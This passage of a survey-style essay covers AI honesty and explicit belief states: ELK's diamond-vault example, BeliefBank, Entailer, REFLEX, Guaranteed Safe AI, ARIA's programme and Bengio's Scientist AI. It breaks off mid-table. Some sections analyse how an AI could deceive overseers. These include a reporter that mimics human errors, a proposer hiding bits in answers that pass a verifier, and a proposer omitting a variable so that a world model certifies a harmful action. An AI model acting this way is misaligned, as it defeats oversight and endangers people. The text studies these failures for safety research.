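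A readable z is not enough to make a model safe. According to a comment on *notes on learning the prior*, one of two remaining routes to safety would be to restrict the model to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret, which would require solving something like the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. At its core is a network called the predictor, which takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage they would like best.

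Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have taken the picture into account. Christiano and colleagues say the clearest case of a model knowing its answer is wrong is when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. This is the completeness problem in a learned system, since the predictor has information about the diamond that its answers leave out.

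An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and probabilities for each dependence. The bridge model is a Bayes net with two variables, the fault and the alarm. The predictor's net is far larger. It takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given, computes probabilities for everything else, and outputs the second part of the video. The people's net has familiar variables, such as the diamond's location, which might be "inside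 the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

A reporter could use these nets in two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table compares their answers.

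| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a faked image | No | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The two reporters give identical answers on the training data, so training gives no reason to prefer the honest one. Adding cases like the last row would not help if people labelled them by watching the video, because they would write "safe". These wrong labels would favour the human simulator, which predicts people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

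People could get better labels by tampering with the camera themselves. Suppose a trusted operator can find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and secretly exploits the ninth. An observer who checks only the 12th, 17th and 90th will be fooled, but the operator can supply the correct label, so a reporter that copies the observer would fail in training. But a reporter that checked all 100 weaknesses, more thoroughly than any person would, could pass while still using only human concepts, and it would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

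AI assistants might extend what people understand, but perhaps not far enough. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to reduce errors. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding gradient descent can build and the understanding scientific inquiry can build with similar computing resources. Imitative generalisation might close this gap by finding the best Bayes net directly. Even assuming the search would succeed, Christiano and colleagues found that this approach didn't solve the problem.

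### A readable model in an alien vocabulary

The best net for predicting the video might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could inspect every variable, arrow and probability in it and still not know which ones describe the diamond. In one of the report's illustrations, a translator checks for the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal.

This affects output match, because a checker can compare an answer with P_M(y | x) only by expressing the question y in M's variables. This is easy for a question about the colour of a pixel in the video, but "the diamond is in the room" first needs a translation, and each reporter provides one. A checker who adopted the human simulator's translation would conclude that "safe" matches the model exactly. A printed model is therefore an explicit belief state only if people can also express their own questions in its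 variables. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues compared the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our own universe. People might eventually find the right correspondence between the code and everyday objects, and it might then seem obviously right, but they could not describe a general procedure for recognising it. Christiano and colleagues did not expect most real mismatches to be as tidy as the one between atoms and solid objects. They worried more about messy ones, because language models already contained many computations that nobody could interpret.

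They also tried to make training favour the direct translator by penalising features of the human simulator. One option was to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only definitions of human concepts. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's network grows, and the model of human reasoning does not. Another was to penalise reporters that use the predictor's finished video, since the translator needs only the earlier computation about the diamond. But if a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, what people will believe is determined before what will happen to the diamond. A penalty on computing time held up better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work and they could not rule out a training set that would give the translator a decisive advantage.

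These conclusions come from argument rather than experiment. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they did not claim that real networks reason with Bayes nets. They showed that ordinary training does not guarantee honesty, but not how often it would produce a human simulator, and they said it was not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Later experiments have measured how much information models contain but leave out of their answers.

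Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. The proposal compares pairs of worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different ones. But a reporter could also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. This approach looks for cases in which the network reaches a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way.

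### BeliefBank: a memory that corrects the model

While ARC studied hypothetical networks, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and their collaborators built working systems around real ones. They stored a network's answers as written beliefs outside it, without changing its weights.

BeliefBank (2021) asked a language model called Macaw yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. It stored each answer as a sentence, a true-or-false label and a strength, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. A separate program, a MaxSAT solver, then compared the answers with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and looked for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty for breaking rules and overruling answers.

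For example, suppose the rule about tails has a weight of 0.8, and the model has also answered, with a strength of 0.3, that a poodle has no tail. Keeping both this answer and "a poodle is a dog" breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Rejecting "a poodle is a dog" carries a penalty of 0.9, while rejecting "a poodle has no tail" carries only 0.3, so the solver changes the label on "a poodle has no tail". A second mechanism used the stored beliefs to improve later answers. When asking the model whether swallows have gills, the system included the model's earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

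Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules taken from existing databases and partly checked by hand. They defined consistency as the share of rules whose conclusion the system believed, out of all the rules whose condition it believed. With both mechanisms, consistency rose from 72.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, which penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69.3 to 86.6. The model on its own accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

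The size of the accuracy gain depends partly on how the test was made. People labelled some of the statements, and the rules then supplied labels for others. The solver therefore enforced the same rules that had produced much of the answer key. It would probably have helped less if the rules had been less reliable.

The solver also introduced errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but this answer was outweighed by many weak rules linking traits such as having a tail and catching mice to being a cat. BeliefBank then recorded that a rat is a cat. An answer reporting this would match the explicit belief state exactly but contradict the model that supplied BeliefBank's information about rats.

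### Entailer and REFLEX: beliefs arranged as reasons

BeliefBank depended on rules from outside the model, while *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) had the language model write its own reasons. For each possible answer to a question, Entailer generated statements that would together imply it. It then used the same model to judge whether each statement was true and whether the implication was valid. It could repeat this process on the statements to build a longer chain, and it chose the answer with the highest-scoring chain.

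A chain scores well if Entailer assigns high confidence to its premises and to the implication that links them to the claim. Entailer's direct answer on whether a suit of armour conducts electricity was uncertain, but it assigned high confidence to the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Suppose the premises scored 0.98 and 0.97 and the implication 0.95. The chain's score would be their product, about 0.90, which is higher than a direct score of, say, 0.6.

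Entailer was about as accurate as the same model answering directly. On 500 science questions from the OBQA test, both scored 75.2%. On 557 questions from QuaRTz, a test about how one quantity affects another, Entailer scored 75.4% and the direct answers 74.1%. Six people from the institute compared 100 of Entailer's explanations with explanations from Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. Tafjord and colleagues did not measure consistency. They assumed the model was generally consistent but acknowledged that it sometimes accepted contradictory statements.

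REFLEX, presented in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), added a solver like BeliefBank's to deal with these contradictions. It used the Entailer model to build a graph of statements, their negations and the rules connecting them, with more than 350 nodes per question on average. The solver then changed labels or discarded rules, choosing the consistent result with the lowest total penalty. In one example, the model labelled as true that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders on the grounds that they are rodents. The graph also contained the model's belief that spiders do not give live birth, and the solver resolved the contradiction in favour of giraffes.

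The table gives the main results as percentages, except for BeliefBank's accuracy, which is an F1 score. The first number in each pair is for the language model alone and the second is for the full system.

| System | Test | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Animals and plants | 72.5 → 97.0 | 69.3 → 86.6 |
| Entailer | OBQA | Not measured | 75.2 → 75.2 |
| Entailer | QuaRTz | Not measured | 74.1 → 75.4 |
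| REFLEX | EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX | OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX | QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

REFLEX made the beliefs much more consistent but barely changed accuracy. The most likely reason for the contrast with BeliefBank is that REFLEX generated its own rules, while BeliefBank was given good ones. Making a model's beliefs agree with one another adds no evidence about the world. For instance, when REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive losing a lung, its graph lacked the rule that a person with two lungs can live without one. Missing rules and false beliefs that the solver did not correct each contributed to about 30% of the errors in a sample of 50.

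### Were Entailer's chains faithful and truthful?

Tafjord and colleagues described Entailer as, to their knowledge, the first system to generate multistep chains of reasoning that were both faithful (the answer follows from the chain) and truthful (the chain reflects the system's own beliefs). Their use of "truthful" is closer to what Evans and colleagues call honesty.

The claim of faithfulness holds for how Entailer selects an answer, because it always picks the one with the highest-scoring chain. Tafjord and colleagues also tested a version that could choose the direct answer when the model was more confident in it. This version lost the guarantee, and its answer differed from the one with the best chain on 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions. Even in the faithful version, the scores come from the network, so a reader can see that "metals conduct electricity" scored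 0.97 but not why.

Faithful reasoning can also be unsound. Entailer could produce an argument even for a false answer, and an early version argued that rabbits have six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct answer was right. They attributed 47% of these failures to bad reasoning, such as near-repetitions of the conclusion, 33% to false beliefs, and the rest to faulty questions.

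The claim of truthfulness depends on what counts as a belief. Tafjord and colleagues said that a model believes X if it answers "yes" to "Is X true?" By that definition, the check ensures that the model believes every statement in a chain. But a model that consistently told the same lie would also pass. Tafjord and colleagues mentioned that a stricter definition could also require the model to accept paraphrases and consequences of X.

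Entailer learned to judge statements partly from 7,013 true-or-false labels that paid workers gave to generated statements. A network could do well on this task by reporting what it takes to be true, like the direct translator, or by predicting what the workers would say, like the human simulator. The two methods would nearly always agree on simple science questions, so Entailer's high scores do not show which one it learned. There is no sign that it misreported its beliefs.

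In a REFLEX example about heating ice, the model accepted that the ice would melt, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. A chain containing only the accepted statements would have passed Entailer's check, even though the model rejected what they implied. Kassner and colleagues made a more careful claim for REFLEX, that its graph faithfully explains the whole system's answer. They made no claim about how the language model inside it reasons.

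### Successors in 2025 and 2026

These systems used networks of at most 11 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards. The contradictions they were built to repair have since become less common. Ren and colleagues found that larger models' answers pass consistency checks more often. Consistent answers make it more reasonable to speak of a model's beliefs.

Some researchers have tried to correct the network itself. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) adopts the definitions of belief from BeliefBank and REFLEX but uses unlearning, which is training that suppresses something a model has learned. It calls beliefs explicit if they appeared directly in the training data and implicit if the model inferred them, for instance that swallows are fish. Even beliefs that are explicit in this sense are not stored anywhere people can read them.

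Most other successors keep the beliefs outside the network and record where they came from. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) stores each belief with the evidence or earlier beliefs that led to it, and records when the system derived it. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a store that logs every revision. It estimates the model's confidence partly by asking the same question eight more times and counting how often the answers agree. An auditor can use such records to trace a bad answer to the message that caused it, which was impossible with an ordinary network, though the records show only what the system wrote down.

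*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each simulated person's degrees of belief as numbers outside the language model. The model puts these beliefs into words when the person speaks and appraises the evidence when the person listens, but only a Bayesian update can change the numbers. This gives more control over how beliefs change, but the language model still supplies the inputs. Suppose such a layer monitored the bridge and held a 0.27 probability of a fault after the alarm. A vibration reading 24.5 times as likely on a faulty bridge as on a sound one should raise this to 0.9. If the language model estimated that the reading was only twice as likely, the update would give about 0.42, even though the arithmetic was correct.

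Readable beliefs also help a system act consistently. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) tested a system that had to identify one person among 200 from an ambiguous description in a limited number of turns. A fixed rule chose each action based on the system's explicit beliefs, and the system succeeded every time in the hardest version of the task. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) had agents write down their beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs in a symbolic language. This substantially reduced the false statements the language model invented but did not eliminate them.

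An agent can also use a written model of someone else's beliefs to influence that person or system. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model translates messages into a graph of beliefs. The agent simulates how an opponent's graph would respond to different messages and chooses one, based on its own evidence, that moves the opponent toward the agent's goal. The design permits persuasion with verified evidence and forbids exploiting a vulnerability. As with the monitor that mentioned only its silent alarm, comparing the messages with the agent's beliefs would not enforce this distinction.

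A language model can also write a new belief state for each question, in the form of a probabilistic program. The program lists the relevant variables and how likely each is given the others, and separate software computes the posterior. Suppose a driver says that the bridge's alarm is going off and that trains sometimes trigger it. The model might write a program with variables for the fault, the train and the alarm, and estimate that a train is passing with probability 0.2. It might also estimate that the alarm on a bridge without a fault goes off with probability 0.5 during a train and 0.05 otherwise. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. With the earlier figures for faults, the probability of a fault falls from 0.27 to about 0.12.

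Anyone can read this program, rerun it and confirm the 0.12, so output match is easy to check. Unlike MYCIN's rules, it also covers a situation that no programmer foresaw. But the 20%, the 0.5 and the choice of variables all came from the language model's weights. If the model had left out the train, the program would have returned 0.27, and nothing in it would have shown that a variable was missing.

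Evans and colleagues noted that strategic delusion is easier for a system that can change its beliefs on demand. A system that writes a new program for every question can do this. A language model biased towards reassuring answers could write a program that implies one, report the result accurately, and write a different program for the next driver. To detect this, a checker would have to compare the programs with one another or with what happened to the bridges, because each answer would match its own program.

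## 2024 onward: guaranteed safe AI and honesty as something to prove

A system that writes a new belief state for every question can match each answer to a model it has just made up. One way to prevent this is to fix the model beforehand, let people examine it, and demand proof that the system's behaviour is acceptable according to that model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed such an arrangement as a general approach to AI safety. It has three components:

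- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit.

Suppose an AI system decides when to open the bridge to traffic. The world model is M, and the specification forbids opening the bridge when the probability of a fault is above 0.01. If the alarm is silent, M implies a fault probability of about 0.002, so the verifier certifies the decision to open. If the alarm sounds, the probability is 0.27, so the verifier issues no certificate and the bridge stays closed.

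The certificate holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact. They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a 100-step plan that is provably safe in the model has at least a 0.999^100 probability, or about 0.90, of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 0.37.

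They argue for proof over testing partly from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Testing has a further weakness with AI, because a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

### How strict each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table lists their six levels of world model and adds what an answer could match at each level.

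| Level | World model | What an answer could match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and code | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A number that nobody can trace to its reasons |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models | A posterior that people can test but may not have audited |
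| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A posterior based on assumptions that people have read |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | What physics implies, at a coarser level of detail |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Only statements that are true in every possible world |

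M would be at Level 3 once bridge engineers had audited it. A Level 1 simulator is a world model but not an explicit belief state, since nobody can read its beliefs. Level 5 is the safest for some purposes but nearly useless for honesty, because a system at that level could assert only logical truths.

Specifications range from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which completely encodes everything people might want. Level 1 uses a panel of human judges, Level 2 uses rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and Level 3 uses handwritten formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 uses logical formulas but relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts in the physical world. At Level 5, AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited, and at Level 6, people write comprehensive formal rules by hand.

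Verifiers range from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Levels 1 to 3 use increasingly systematic tests. At Levels 4 and 5, automated tools search for inputs that make the system fail. Verifiers at Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, and a Level 8 verifier also gives a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above.

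### Writing honesty as a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues mention that one might require an AI system to be "truthful", but they don't write out a specification for this. They do discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model. They expect similar trouble with a rule that an AI system must never lie.

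Their framework allows a different rule, which they did not propose. It replaces the AI's own beliefs with the world model. The verifier must prove that every answer q the system releases passes the output match test,

|q − P_M(y | x)| ≤ e.

A verifier could prove once that the system's code never breaks the rule, or it could check each answer just before release. The second method would work even if a neural network had produced the answer.

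The verifier can use bounds on P_M(y | x) instead of its exact value. If it can prove that the value is between l and u, an answer q with tolerance e passes whenever q − e ≤ l and u ≤ q + e. For an answer of 0.27 with a tolerance of 0.01, it must prove that the value is between 0.26 and 0.28. If it can prove only that the value is between 0.20 and 0.35, no answer can pass, because that range is wider than twice the tolerance. Proving tight bounds for a large model can take a lot of computation, which was also a problem for the first Scientist AI design.

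The world model may be uncertain. Suppose engineers know only that the alarm goes off on somewhere between 5% and 20% of sound bridges. M then becomes a set of models, and the probability of a fault after an alarm ranges from about 0.08 to 0.27. No single figure is within 0.01 of every value in that range, so the system would have to state the range. The specification would also need to forbid ranges much wider than the model's, because otherwise a system could answer "between 0 and 1" to everything.

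A proof of output match still holds when M is wrong, because it covers only whether the answer agrees with M. An error in M does weaken the proof that opening the bridge is safe, since that proof is about what will happen to the traffic. An honesty certificate is therefore easier to keep valid than a safety certificate, but it guarantees less.

It also leaves out what listeners conclude, so the monitor that mentions only its silent alarm would still get a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes in the world. A rule against misleading drivers would be about outcomes, so the world model would have to predict what drivers infer from what they hear.

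### Does the proposing AI have to be honest?

A verifier checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI that proposes actions, and the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret that AI. Finding a proof may take a very capable system, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. On this view, nobody needs to know whether the AI is honest, because a plan that violates the specification will not get a certificate even if the AI lies about it.

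This is convincing for anything M represents, but a proposer may have information that M lacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 bridges, the alarm stays silent on 9,330, 20 of which have faults. M gives each of the 9,330 a fault probability of about 0.002, so the verifier would certify opening any of them. A proposer that also read vibration sensors might be able to identify the 20. If it proposed opening only those, every certificate would be valid and every open bridge would have a fault, because M is accurate for the 9,330 as a group but not for the bridges this proposer selects. Designers could make M use worst-case assumptions about the proposer's choices, but then every bridge that might have a fault would stay closed.

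The third requirement, completeness, therefore still matters. The proposer doesn't have to be honest, but the world model has to include every harmful possibility the proposer could exploit.

A dishonest proposer could also hide messages in outputs that pass the check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, recommends requiring proof that a solution is unique as well as correct. The proposer could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit. The honesty rule above fails this requirement. With a tolerance of 0.01 and answers to four decimal places, all 200 answers from 0.2587 to 0.2786 would pass after an alarm, so a proposer could send more than seven bits with each answer by choosing among them. Requiring M's figure rounded to two decimal places would leave 0.27 as the only passing answer.

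The case for ignoring the proposer's honesty is weakest when the same AI helped to write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think people may not be able to write accurate enough models of very complex systems by hand, and one of their alternatives is to have language models write probabilistic programs. Suppose the proposer writes M and leaves out the possibility that a crew has disconnected the alarm. When a crew has done so, the probability of a fault is 0.02, which is above the limit of 0.01. Under the incomplete model, the alarm's silence is evidence against a fault and the probability is only 0.002, so the verifier certifies opening the bridge. The proof contains no mistake, and it would be the same whether the AI left the variable out by accident or on purpose.

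The honesty rule would not help either, because the AI, if asked about the bridge, would report 0.002, which matches the model it had written. This is close to what Evans and colleagues called strategic delusion, except that the false belief is in M and the AI may know it is false.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts the danger and opposes fully automating the work, because errors or hidden aims in the AI could pass into the model. It recommends narrow AI assistants for human experts, who should ideally be able to audit the whole model. An audit would probably be enough for M, since a bridge engineer would know that crews disconnect alarms. In a model with thousands of variables, an auditor would have to notice what was missing, which is much harder than checking what is there. Other AI systems could search for counterexamples, but they might miss the same things. The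 Level 2 test would catch a missing variable only if one of the human-made models used in the test included it.

### Does the approach avoid ELK?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report the information it has when people cannot check the report. Researchers disagree about whether guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem, but they broadly agree that the problem would return if developers trained a network to predict raw sensor data and then searched inside it for variables such as the diamond's location.

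Supporters of the framework see two other ways to get a world model. Developers could train a network to predict the variables that define harm, such as whether the bridge has a fault. People couldn't read the network's reasoning, but its prediction of harm would be one of its outputs. Alternatively, people could write the world model by hand with help from language models and choose variables whose meaning they already know.

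Sceptics reply that the problem remains, now as a question about what the variables mean. Developers can train a network to predict whether the diamond is in the vault, but only on examples that people can label, and success on those examples doesn't show what the output means elsewhere. A network trained on inspectors' reports, for instance, might learn to predict faults (a direct translator) or to predict what inspectors would write (a human simulator). Sceptics would accept a handwritten model as a solution to ELK if people could read it and it predicted the relevant variables as well as the AI does, but they think building such a model is the hard part.

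Supporters answer that the model doesn't have to predict everything. An engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the climate. A world model can also be simpler than the behaviour it is used to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well. Developers could train a network to predict legal moves, estimate how often it is wrong, and then prove that a chess program cannot lose within a given number of moves according to the learned rules. If the network ever predicted something that did not happen, they could switch the chess program off.

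Chess is a favourable example for the supporters because everyone can see the board. A mistaken prediction about a hidden crack may go unnoticed until an inspection or a collapse. The supporters' case is good for variables that people can define exactly or measure afterwards, such as whether a program has copied itself to another computer, but much weaker for variables whose values people could not determine even in hindsight. Level 4 specifications have the same problem, since the proof relies on a neural network to classify which physical states count as, for example, harm.

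The honesty rule has the same problem, because something must first translate the system's sentence into M's variables. If a neural network does the translating, the certificate shows that the number matches M's answer to the translated question, which may not be the question the driver asked.

### Objections to feasibility

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to several objections, many of them from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson pointed out that the guarantee for the Perseverance lander covered only its onboard software. Nobody had proved that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running.

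The reply concedes that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be vague and still useful as long as its predictions are true. For example, it could predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, not the exact temperature. This also answers Dickson's complaint that a proof would need a complete description of the starting conditions. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with observations and switch to a more conservative policy if they diverge.

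Viruses are a harder case. Dickson argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. According to the reply, it would be enough to prove that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety rule.

Such caution is less practical under an honesty rule. A system that controls a bridge can keep it closed when the model is vague, but a system that answers questions still has to give an answer. Vague models give wide ranges, and a range of 0.08 to 0.27 is far less useful to a driver than a reliable 0.27. If engineers widened M further to be sure of covering the truth, the system would stay honest but its answers would become less informative.

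Another objection is that proofs might cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next few steps. This is a good answer for power grids and robots, but a weaker one for a forecast about the next 20 years, because a backup can't undo the effects of advice that people have already acted on.

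People are especially hard to model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the model behind a guardrail must cover social and mental life, because AI actions have unforeseen social consequences as well as physical ones. He also wants this model built from conventional software or symbolic rules, because nobody can safely extrapolate from tests of a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. If a driver is told that the alarm is silent, the set would include concluding that the bridge is sound. The verifier would then reject the misleading reply, but it might also reject many harmless replies that some driver could misunderstand.

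*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends the method for fields with settled science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. An honesty specification would therefore suit a system that reports probabilities for a fixed list of events, but not the general-purpose assistants that people most often suspect of lying.

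### ARIA's programme and the models built so far

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI systems (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

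ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled the award in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director.

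Ammann also reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by producing tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. ARIA has stopped trying to demonstrate a gatekeeper itself, though it could still produce tools that others use to build one.

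By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists 22 theory projects on the mathematics of world models, specifications and certificates. The theory projects aim to define the languages in which people and AI systems would write all three.

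Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She also considers it an open question how much the approach depends on the AI being aligned and reliable. Her view is more cautious than the claim that a checked proof makes the proposer's honesty irrelevant, and the example of the disconnected alarm supports her caution.

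Existing explicit models of physical systems are narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues cite handwritten models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, which operate in conditions their builders know or control. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error. In ARIA's programme, a team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. ARIA doesn't say how large these models are and reports no proofs about them.

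Proofs about software have reached a far larger scale. A decade ago, an American defence programme showed that formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carried people. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

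These results largely remove the old doubt that the framework's proofs would always require too much expert labour. We learn much less from them about world models, because a proof about software can ignore most of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of AI translating a program into another language, where the world model consists only of limits on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For the bridge, the proof takes four lines of arithmetic, and the hard part is finding out whether 0.02, 0.9 and 0.05 are right.

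Ammann hopes to extend the methods to climate science, epidemiology and economics, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence is mixed. She notes that in such fields verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. In REFLEX, greater consistency barely improved accuracy.

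## 2025: the first Scientist AI design and the cost of checking its answers

Dalrymple and colleagues left open where a good world model would come from. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who collaborates with Dalrymple, proposed training neural networks to produce one. His May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists* described a network that reads data and generates theories to explain it, producing each theory roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. A second network would learn only from the first and answer questions by averaging over the theories.

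Bengio wanted the system to weigh many theories because several can fit almost any dataset yet disagree about a new case. Ordinary training may settle on one of them without anyone noticing. If that theory is wrong, the system can be confidently wrong about whether an action is safe. A system that weighed all the plausible theories could block an action whenever the probability of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold chosen by people.

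Bengio's 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed a stricter rule. Given data D, a context c and an action a, the system would search for a theory H for which P(H, harm | a, c, D) is above the threshold, and would reject the action if it found one. The prior would favour short theories, so a theory that takes L bits to write down might start with a probability proportional to 2^(−L). Training would favour theories that translate into natural language and back with little loss, so people would not have to interpret the activity inside the network.

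### Readable theories, unreadable answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned these posts into a research plan. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories made of statements linked by cause and effect, and an inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns a probability for Y. Ideally that probability is

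P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(Y | X, τ),

where the sum runs over every theory τ. Suppose the data, including tonight's alarm on the bridge, leave three theories about how often the alarm goes off when there is no fault:

| False alarms on bridges without a fault | Posterior probability of the theory | Probability of a fault tonight, if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
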